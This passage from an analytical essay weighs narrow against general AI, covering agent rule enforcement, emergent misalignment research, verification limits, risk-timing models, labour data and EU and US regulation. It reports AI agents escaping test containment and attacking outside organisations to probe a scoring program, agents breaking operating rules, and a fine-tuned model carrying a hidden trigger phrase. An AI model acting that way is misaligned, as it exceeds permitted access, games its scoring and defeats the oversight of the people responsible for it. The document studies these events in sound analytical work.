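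*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules for three such agents, which handled airline bookings, in-car requests and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and nearly all of those needed only simple checks. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. With the checks in place, they broke none, because the code rejects any forbidden action.

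The agents completed a larger share of tasks with the checks than without them in every comparison that used the same tools, although some of the increases were small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues think the agents benefited from being told why an action had failed, because they could then try a permitted one. Limiting the tools also helped. In the medical test, replacing two all-purpose commands with eight specific ones reduced the share of tasks with a known violation from 39% to 23%, before the researchers added any checks.

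Code could not enforce rules about tone, stop an agent from inventing facts, or decide whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. A language model wrote the medical rules, so the 74% may not hold for the rules a real hospital would write.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers who fine-tune a model usually hope to change how it does one task and nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on one task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did.

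The reason for the bad code mattered. When the examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a class on security, the fine-tuned model did not become hostile. One explanation is that a general habit of harming the user fits the original examples as well as a narrow habit of writing bad code does, so training on them strengthened the general habit. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared in the question, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

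Later researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and that a very small change to the network could cause it. The change replaces a single table of parameters *W* with *W* + *ab*ᵀ, where *a* is one column of numbers and *b*ᵀ one row. The affected models may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests can miss the problem.

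Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions would draw misaligned answers. That might eventually help testers choose their questions.

These experiments used deliberately bad examples, and Betley and colleagues saw no such change when they fine-tuned the model on secure code. The risk is therefore lower for a company with clean data, but one that fine-tunes a model on twenty years of its own software may unknowingly include insecure code.

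### How to test whether a system is narrow

A buyer or an inspector needs four kinds of test:

1. Measure performance on the task, using realistic cases that the developer did not use in training.
2. Measure what the system can do outside the task. Testers should try hard to get an answer, for example by rephrasing questions and removing the instruction if they can. They should also ask ordinary open-ended questions, in case fine-tuning has changed the system's behaviour.
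3. Retrain a copy for a short time on something it is not supposed to do, and repeat the off-task tests. Do the same with harmless text, which may be enough to remove a safeguard.
4. Try unusual input, such as damaged files, other languages, disguised requests and documents that contain the knowledge the system is supposed to lack.

Testers should examine the complete product, including any software it can operate. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that followed the rules in a text-only test could start taking high-risk actions when given tools, even with the same instructions. It also recommends counting the forbidden actions that a safeguard blocks, because an agent that keeps attempting them is safe only as long as the safeguard works.

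Suppose the hospital is choosing between three letter sorters. System A is a general model instructed to sort letters. System B is a general model that the vendor has fine-tuned to try to remove its other skills. System C is a small language model trained only on hospital letters. The off-task questions are about chemistry and have four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. All the scores are invented.

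| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters sorted correctly | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Chemistry questions right, asked plainly | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| Chemistry questions right, after serious attempts to get an answer | 81% | 31% | 25% |
| Chemistry questions right, after short retraining | 84% | 78% | 29% |
| Harmful answers to open-ended questions | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Unusual letters sorted correctly | 93% | 88% | 71% |

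System A scored 8%, which is worse than guessing and shows that it was refusing to answer. Testers got most of the answers out of it once they tried. System B looks narrow until the retraining test, when it reaches 78%. System C reached only 29% after the same retraining, so most of B's chemistry knowledge must have been in the model already. As a side effect, B's fine-tuning also seems to have made it give harmful answers that A does not.

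System C is the only narrow one, but it is the worst at sorting unusual letters. The hospital might reasonably buy A and restrict its output to department names, because nobody can misuse knowledge of chemistry that the system doesn't output. If a vendor publishes a model for anyone to download, this restriction would offer little protection, because users could remove it. C would then be the safest choice, and the vendor would need to improve how it sorts unusual letters.

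Testers sometimes combine results into one score. If *a* is the share of on-topic requests that a system accepts and *r* is the share of off-topic requests that it refuses, Lei and colleagues calculate

2*ar* / (*a* + *r*).

A system that accepts everything scores zero, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. A single score can still be misleading. The highest-scoring model, at about 80%, rejected more than a quarter of the on-topic questions in English.

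The number of tests limits how low a failure rate a tester can establish. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases. The result holds only for cases like those in the test.

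### Whether narrow systems are easier to assure

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that developers should build well-scoped systems. Most of the paper criticises the ideologies they see behind the pursuit of AGI, but it also argues that engineers can test a system for safety once they have stated its purpose and the conditions under which it should work. Nobody can specify a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do anything for anyone.

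The survey by Hong and colleagues offers some support. Of the 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents they reviewed, only five had rules that were precise enough to check and applied to all of an agent's tasks. All five were for agents with a limited job, but 20 of the 25 sets for such agents had no rules of this kind. A limited scope therefore makes such rules possible but does not guarantee them.

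A general system can sometimes be specified precisely. A computer processor can run any program, but its maker can state exactly what each instruction should do. After a division fault in Intel's Pentium chip became public in 1994, the company used mathematical proof much more to check its arithmetic circuits. A general language model is harder to check because nobody can write down the correct answer to every request.

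Many narrow systems have a milder form of the same problem. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a tester can check a program's move in every one. An invoice reader also has one task, but there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 dots, and there is no formula for identifying which of them show a readable date. Narrowing the task makes it much clearer which cases to test, but it makes complete testing possible only when the number of inputs is small or the rules are exact.

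### What the unverifiability argument proves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that only narrow AI can have a lasting, automatic guarantee of safety. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what one program can find out about others.

Suppose we had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever do something unsafe. For any program *M*, we could build a new program that runs *M* in isolation and then, if *M* finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when *M* finishes, so we could use the checker to tell whether any given program finishes. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

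Gumbau Mezquita extends this to systems that rewrite themselves. If a method of self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. He argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand everything the first one does would be just as hard to verify.

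These theorems rule out a checker that works for every program, but they allow proofs about particular ones. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They could do so because they designed the program with the proof in mind. A checker may also return "don't know" and reject any program it cannot prove safe, although it will then reject some safe ones.

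Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this. He writes that anyone can in principle check a single fixed, finite system by going through all its possibilities, though this may take impossibly long, as it would for chess. He also says the theorems do not show that any particular self-modifying system is unsafe.

He also uses "narrow" in an unusual sense, for systems that work within a limited kind of logic or that have stopped changing what they compute. A language model with fixed parameters and a limited memory could count as narrow in the second sense, even if it can discuss every subject taught at a university. An invoice program written in an ordinary programming language is task-specific, but Rice's theorem applies to that language just as it does to an AGI. The theorems therefore give no general reason to prefer task-specific systems.

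Changes to a tested system need care because a certificate covers only the version that somebody tested. If the vendor updates a hospital's model every month, the hospital has a new system to test every month. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any fixed, finite set of tests, some program passes them all and fails elsewhere. Betley and colleagues built a practical example, a model that misbehaved only after a certain phrase.

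### Narrow systems that failed

A narrow system can be dangerous if its subject is dangerous. Urbina and colleagues, who used a model to search for new medicines, reported in 2022 that they had redirected it towards toxic compounds as an exercise. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the compounds, which would have taken skill and materials. But the model did not need general intelligence to propose them, and a test for unrelated abilities would not have revealed the danger.

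A narrow system may also perform badly. The American company Epic sold hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and published the results in 2021. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic disputed the findings. The model's single, clearly stated purpose had not ensured that someone outside the company tested it before hundreds of hospitals were using it.

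Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from a program that only sent orders to stock markets. According to the American financial regulator, the firm installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer kept track of how many shares it had already bought or sold. It made about four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight's program had a narrow purpose but still contained a function that nobody wanted, and checking everything the installed software could do might have revealed it before trading began.

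## Weighing what is gained and lost by stopping short of human-level systems

Choosing a narrow system usually means giving something up. In the invented comparison of letter sorters, the only narrow one was the worst at sorting unusual letters, but a hospital could estimate how much those mistakes would cost. Society has much less information for estimating what it would gain or lose by stopping short of human-level machines. People might wait longer for new medicines or never get them, but building the machines may put people out of work, concentrate power in a few companies or lead to machines that escape human control.

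### The claim that tools are nearly enough

When the best AI systems were all specialised, it was easy to believe that specialised systems were enough. Deep Blue could not sort mail, but being able to would not have helped it win at chess. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead of AGI in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that specialised systems are still broadly enough. Aguirre writes that tools could give people "(almost) everything" they want from AI. People have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and some of the most capable, such as programs for scientific prediction, are narrow. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so he would give them better instruments rather than build digital replacements.

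He concedes that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks people lose little by waiting, because they can build AGI later if someone finds a safe way to do it, and almost everyone would still benefit. That is true of a short wait, but many people alive today would not survive a long one. He also acknowledges that tools could help criminals design weapons, impersonate people or manipulate them. His answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear…maybe".

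In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is more confident. His "humanist superintelligence" would be far better than people in a field such as medicine, but would mostly stay in that field and have limited autonomy. He hopes it will bring "almost all the benefits of AI" while avoiding the most extreme risks.

His main evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program that diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By his account it solved 85% of them, while human doctors managed about 20% at most and needed many more expensive tests. The doctors in that study worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real hospital. MAI-DxO is software that makes a general language model act as a panel of doctors, rather than a medical model itself, and it got its best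 results with OpenAI's o3. This specialised product therefore depends on somebody having built a general model first.

Suleyman also gives the example of an AI companion that helps people learn, work and feel supported. Such a companion covers about as many subjects as an ordinary chatbot, so his proposal limits a system's purpose and autonomy more than the underlying model's capabilities.

*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) describes the launch as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race to build AGI. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Those two aims conflict if a less careful rival can move faster. Suleyman acknowledges this and says that solving the problem will take coordination between companies and governments.

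### What a general system could add

Some problems span more than one field. Suppose several people in a town develop pneumonia in the same week. A program that analyses chest X-rays can detect the pneumonia, but finding the cause may mean connecting the patients' addresses, the direction of the wind and a badly maintained cooling tower on a hotel roof. Specialised programs could do each part of the work once somebody suspected the tower, but a system with knowledge of medicine, weather and buildings is more likely to identify it as a possible cause in the first place.

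Other jobs are too rare to justify a specialised model. At the invented prices used earlier, a specialised model that cost $200,000 needed 21 million queries to pay for itself. A museum that wants to sort 3,000 letters in an old regional dialect will never need that many, but it could pay $30 to use a general model. There are a great many jobs like this, and together they may be worth more than the famous applications, though nobody has added up their value.

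Both arguments favour breadth, and existing general models already provide a good deal of it. Neither argument shows that a system has to act alone or match the best experts in every field. A general model that only answers questions could point to the cooling tower, and Aguirre's proposal allows such a model.

The case for going all the way to human level depends more on research. If a machine could do everything a scientist does, a laboratory could run thousands of copies of it, and progress would no longer be limited by the number of trained people. Recent results make this more plausible, but they are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's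 AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* describes a collection from October 2026. Many of the papers come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that results without them could contain errors.

Faster thinking would probably speed up medicine less than mathematics, because researchers would still have to test each new drug in cells, in animals and then in patients, and some side effects take years to appear. A machine could choose better drugs to test and so waste fewer trials, which would be a large benefit, but it could not quickly determine a drug's long-term effects.

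### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Even a modest speed-up in medicine would matter to people who are ill now. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work made the dangers of superintelligence widely known, starts from their position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Going without superintelligence, like refusing the operation, is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population, and nearly 1.9 billion over 30 years.

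His simplest model asks whether building superintelligence immediately would raise the life expectancy of people alive today. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years without it. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

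(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the limit at 33%.

These limits come from comparing superintelligence with life as it is now, not with what specialised AI could achieve. If specialised AI alone raised the 40 years to 50, the 33% limit would fall to 17%. If it raised them to 60, superintelligence would add nothing on this measure and no risk would be worth taking. The 97% limit would hardly change. Bostrom's willingness to accept very high risks therefore depends on an enormous extension of life that only superintelligence could deliver.

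In a second model, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows how long they should wait to maximise life expectancy:

| Chance of catastrophe at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
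| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The entry for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year looks bizarre. Under the model, it is best to go ahead immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The result is also fragile, since the recommended wait goes from nothing to 29 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before.

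Overall, Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The paper also contains an argument for tools, which is that the better they keep people alive, the less reason there is to hurry towards superintelligence. Suppose it became clear that ordinary medicine or specialised AI would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence at about the risk of death they now face in 9.5 years (five years at the present rate plus 45 at a tenth of it). Bostrom doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, partly because clinical trials are slow.

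Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

"Accelerating" describes only half of Bostrom's advice, but there are good reasons to resist his conclusion. His model counts only people already alive, so it leaves the loss of future generations out of the harm of extinction. He acknowledges this and says a full judgement would need to consider other factors. Under the model, any gamble that raises average life expectancy is also acceptable, even though most of the people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to it.

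### Imitation, wages and power

Even if superintelligence did bring longer lives, someone would still have to decide who received the income from it. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the answer depends partly on what developers set out to build. Machines can automate a worker's job or augment the worker by making new tasks possible. As machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever owns the machines, but when machines make workers more valuable, the workers can insist on a share of the income.

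Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating humans is a modest ambition. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have produced plenty of clay pots and tunics, but no vaccines. He adds that American law taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, which encourages firms to replace workers even when helping them would create more value.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one worker's job may augment another's. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps automated that skill and the drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could then do similar work.

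The paper has a model of how this happens. Firms need two tasks done, such as finding the way and driving. Every worker can drive, but only a minority know the way. Suppose each worker has two hours and could earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere, and that one who knows the way produces 1 by doing both tasks. (These figures are invented.) If an AI finds the way, every worker can spend both hours driving and produce 2. The model then subtracts a share, say 40%, because splitting the tasks is less efficient, and another share, say 20%, to pay for the AI. That leaves

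2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

If workers are scarce enough to receive all of this, an unskilled worker's income rises from 0.6 to 0.96. A skilled worker used to earn between 0.6 and 1, depending on how well he bargained, so he may lose a little. Total wages rise and inequality falls, even though the developer aimed only to replace a human skill.

This result holds only if some task is left for people. A person still has to drive when an app handles navigation, but not when the car drives itself. The more tasks a system can do, the less likely it is that automating one will create work for people in another, so the model is more reassuring about narrow automation than about human-level AI.

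*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) rejects the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague and poorly tested. Brynjolfsson had used Amazon as an example of augmenting bookshops, and the paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. It blames the economic arrangements that concentrate the wealth from automation, not Turing's test. It also asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automating manual work.

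Aguirre shares some of this concern about ownership. He fears that AGI would concentrate power in the companies or governments that control it, or in the machines themselves. But he also expects tools to displace a great many workers, so stopping short of AGI would reduce the problem without solving it. He thinks some form of basic income or shared assets will probably be necessary.

### What has happened to young workers

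The first test of these ideas used American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while experienced workers' employment stayed stable. Most of the change was in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, as the Turing Trap would predict. The paper's August 2026 version, with data to June, reports a gap of 19% but finds no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

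Iscenko and Millet (2026) agree that young workers in these fields are struggling, but do not think AI is the most plausible explanation. Others have found similar drops since 2022 in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford.

Results from other countries are mixed. The German figures below come from the ifo Institute, as reported in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The French figures come from a study that Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues summarise in *Generative AI* and Bertheau discusses in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026). The Canadian figures come from Statistics Canada, as reported in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

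| Country and measure | Young workers in exposed jobs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, full-time employment since 2022, ages 20 to 24 | Down 14% | Workers of all ages in exposed jobs: up 1.8% |
| France, permanent hires since late 2022, ages 21 to 29 | Down 28.3% | Same ages in the least exposed jobs: down 7.5% |
| Canada, hiring rate from 2022 to 2026, ages 15 to 29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | Same ages in jobs with low exposure: from 4.0% to 3.3% |

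Germany and France resemble the United States, but in Canada hiring fell less in the jobs that AI could most easily take over. Infobae also reports that Eurofound, a European Union agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell by about 11% for people aged 15 to 29 and by about 13% for those aged 30 to 49.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the payroll data, since a graduate who cannot get a programming job may take a different one. Employers may also be shrinking slowly by not replacing people who leave, or not shrinking at all. In France, firms that used AI intensively had roughly as many employees as other firms, and fewer people were leaving their jobs.

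Showing that AI caused the changes is even harder. The rate of hiring in Canadian coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The ifo researchers mention population changes and longer periods of training as other possible causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the whole field as being at a very early stage.

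From these studies, I think something has probably gone wrong for young people entering exposed occupations in several countries, and AI is a likely but unproven part of the reason.

This evidence is also only indirect evidence about AGI. Any effects so far involve general models that are already on sale, so stopping there would not reverse them. A more capable system might also affect experienced workers, who have so far been largely spared.

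### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills that OpenAI had meant to contain. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says the system spent four and a half days on its task, got out onto the internet and entered four other organisations. He says it did no enormous harm, and treats the incident as an early warning.

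METR investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

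Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. By then, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had signed a letter, quoted by Democracy Now!, asking the American government to support ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems.

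Poor containment was the most direct cause. OpenAI's isolation failed and Anthropic set up its tests wrongly, so an opponent of limits on AI can reasonably say that engineers should fix the containment. But the agents also had enough autonomy to work for days without a person approving each step, and enough skill to use openings their developers had missed. The September incident came after OpenAI had spent the summer tightening its controls, which suggests containment needs constant repair as the systems improve.

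Tegmark describes such agents as having goals of their own. In METR's account, the agents were interested in the scoring program, as one would expect of systems trying to score well. This account is less dramatic but not much more reassuring, because the agents attacked another company to learn about the program when nobody had asked them to.

The incidents are harder to blame on generality. A narrow hacking system with the same freedom and the same weak containment might have done the same, while a general system that could only display a plan would not have. The incidents support limits on autonomy and dangerous skills more directly than limits on breadth.

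### A calculation with invented units

An expected-value calculation shows how the benefits and dangers combine. Suppose general AI is worth 100 units if all goes well, tools are worth 60, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If *p* is the chance that general AI leads to catastrophe, its expected value is

(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 1,000 = 100 − 1,100*p*.

This is more than 60 only if *p* is below 40/1,100, or about 3.6%. If tools are worth 90, the limit falls to about 0.9%. In general, with *G* for the value of general AI, *T* for the value of tools and *C* for the cost of a catastrophe, building general AI pays only if

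*p* < (*G* − *T*) / (*G* + *C*).

| Cost of a catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk if tools are worth 60 | Highest acceptable risk if tools are worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Aguirre and Suleyman would put the value of tools at 90 or more, since both expect tools to deliver almost all the benefits. Someone who thinks only a superhuman researcher can defeat ageing would put it far below 60. The two sides also disagree about *p*, which nobody can measure yet.

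The harm assigned to a catastrophe matters just as much. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same formula, with *G* at 1,400 years, *T* at 40 and *C* at zero, so an immediate death means no more years of life but carries no further penalty. If the loss of future generations counted as another 100,000 years, the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 1.3%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if a few of them decide for everyone.

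The calculation assumes that tools are perfectly safe, but a tool could also cause a catastrophe, for example if a virology system helped someone start a pandemic. If tools carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as the one assumed for general AI, their expected value would fall from 60 to 49.4, and the acceptable risk for general AI would rise from 3.6% to 4.6%.

It also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the benefits are spread evenly over a century, and ten years of research would cut the risk of general AI from 5% to 1%. Building general AI now is worth 100 − 55 = 45, and using only tools for the whole century is worth 60. Using tools for ten years and then building general AI is worth 6 + 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about 85. Waiting is best with these numbers, although people who die during the ten years would get none of the later benefit.

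A single total does not show who gains and who loses. The owners of a general system might receive most of the 100 units, while everyone would suffer the catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out competition. If a rival is certain to build the same machine at the same risk, a company that stops gives up its own share of the benefits without preventing anything, so stopping makes sense only if enough rivals stop too.

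## Rules that would favour narrow systems, and whether they could hold

Few companies will give up general AI while their rivals carry on, so people who want narrower systems usually ask for rules. These range from rules that only affect what public bodies buy to a worldwide ban on a kind of machine.

### Buying the narrow tool first

Relins and Birks (2026) propose a mild rule for the police in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Under this rule, the police should prefer a narrow tool to a general model if the tool can do the job and they have the data and expertise to build it.

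Their main reason is that the builder of a narrow tool has to address safety while building it. To train a system that matches faces, developers need labelled photographs and a definition of a correct match. They can then calculate its error rate and compare it across ethnic groups. A police force that wants a general model to summarise witness statements only has to write a prompt. There is no agreed standard for a correct summary, and one that contains only true sentences can still leave out the detail that matters. Bias is also harder to measure when it lies in the choice of words, such as calling one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed".

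Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow policing tools have a poor record too. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Because the tool was narrow, it was clear what the force should have tested, but this did not ensure that the force tested it.

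Relins and Birks do not think a human reviewer makes a general model safe. An officer can compare a face match with everything else he knows about a suspect, but to check a summary of 300 pages he would have to read them all, which is the work the software was supposed to save. This is somewhat overstated, because a reviewer can check the facts in a summary against page references quite quickly, though he would not find omissions that way.

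The proposal would let an agency use a general model if it lacks training data, the task is too new, or a narrow tool would cost too much, provided it records the reason. Relins and Birks expect many such cases. In policing, however, they also want to pause all operational use of general models until researchers know how the models behave in particular police tasks, so police could not use these exceptions until the pause ended. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could suspend its approval if a vendor changed the model.

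Vendors could try to avoid the rule by presenting a general model as a narrow product. Relins and Birks therefore classify a product by the model inside it, and treat a whole process as general if a general model performs any step. This closes the loophole but also covers systems to which their reasons hardly apply. For example, a general model that can only output one of a hospital's twelve department names has an error rate that anyone can measure. It would make sense for the rule to also consider how limited the output is.

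An agency that wants a general model can also describe the job so broadly that no narrow tool qualifies, for example by asking for "an assistant for all paperwork". Its staff may start using a general model without waiting for the agency to buy one, since much of the use of general AI in public services began with individual employees.

### Rules tied to a stated purpose

Product law also covers private sellers, and much of it already assumes that a product has a specific purpose. In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, although Congress has exempted some programs that support doctors. For most devices that need review before sale, the manufacturer must show that the product has the same intended use as a device already on the market and is about as safe and effective. If a program finds bleeding in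 brain scans, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask how many bleeds it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

A general chatbot may answer questions about a patient's headache, but its maker does not sell it for diagnosis. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from advertising, design and other circumstances. Under its regulations, though, a maker's knowledge that doctors use the product for something else is not enough by itself to show that the maker intends that use. Device law can therefore put a narrow product at a disadvantage, because the developer of a diagnostic program has to pay for a review, while a competitor that sells a general assistant may not be covered by device law.

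The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is similarly based on a system's intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if that purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and many police uses, or if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most uses on the list, providers assess their own systems, and national authorities can inspect them later.

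One provision does favour narrow systems. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The Act's preamble gives the example of sorting incoming documents into categories.

General models fit this scheme badly because the customer chooses the purpose after the sale. For example, a small firm might use a chatbot to rank job applicants even though the developer's terms forbid using it for hiring. Under the Act, the firm can then count as the provider of a high-risk system. It would have little chance of meeting a provider's duties, because it did not train the model and knows little about the data. The authorities may never find out unless an applicant complains.

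The EU responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever a model's stated purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that exceeds this amount but only transcribes speech does not count. Providers of general models must document them, inform companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

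A company that fine-tunes a general model normally takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few customers use that much. Exemption from the extra rules gives narrow models a small advantage, but the Act still lets developers build general ones.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

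| EU rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In late 2026, therefore, the rules for general models applied, while the main rules based on purpose did not.

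### Liability and licences for the riskiest combination

Aguirre wants the law to depend on what a system can do rather than what its maker says it is for. A victim usually has to show that a company was careless, but under strict liability, which many countries apply to explosives and wild animals, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible for the system.

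A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was narrow, weak, passive or small, or that it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The developer would prepare the argument, known as a safety case, and a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve it. Aguirre would later add licences, with requirements that depend on the same three properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
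|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
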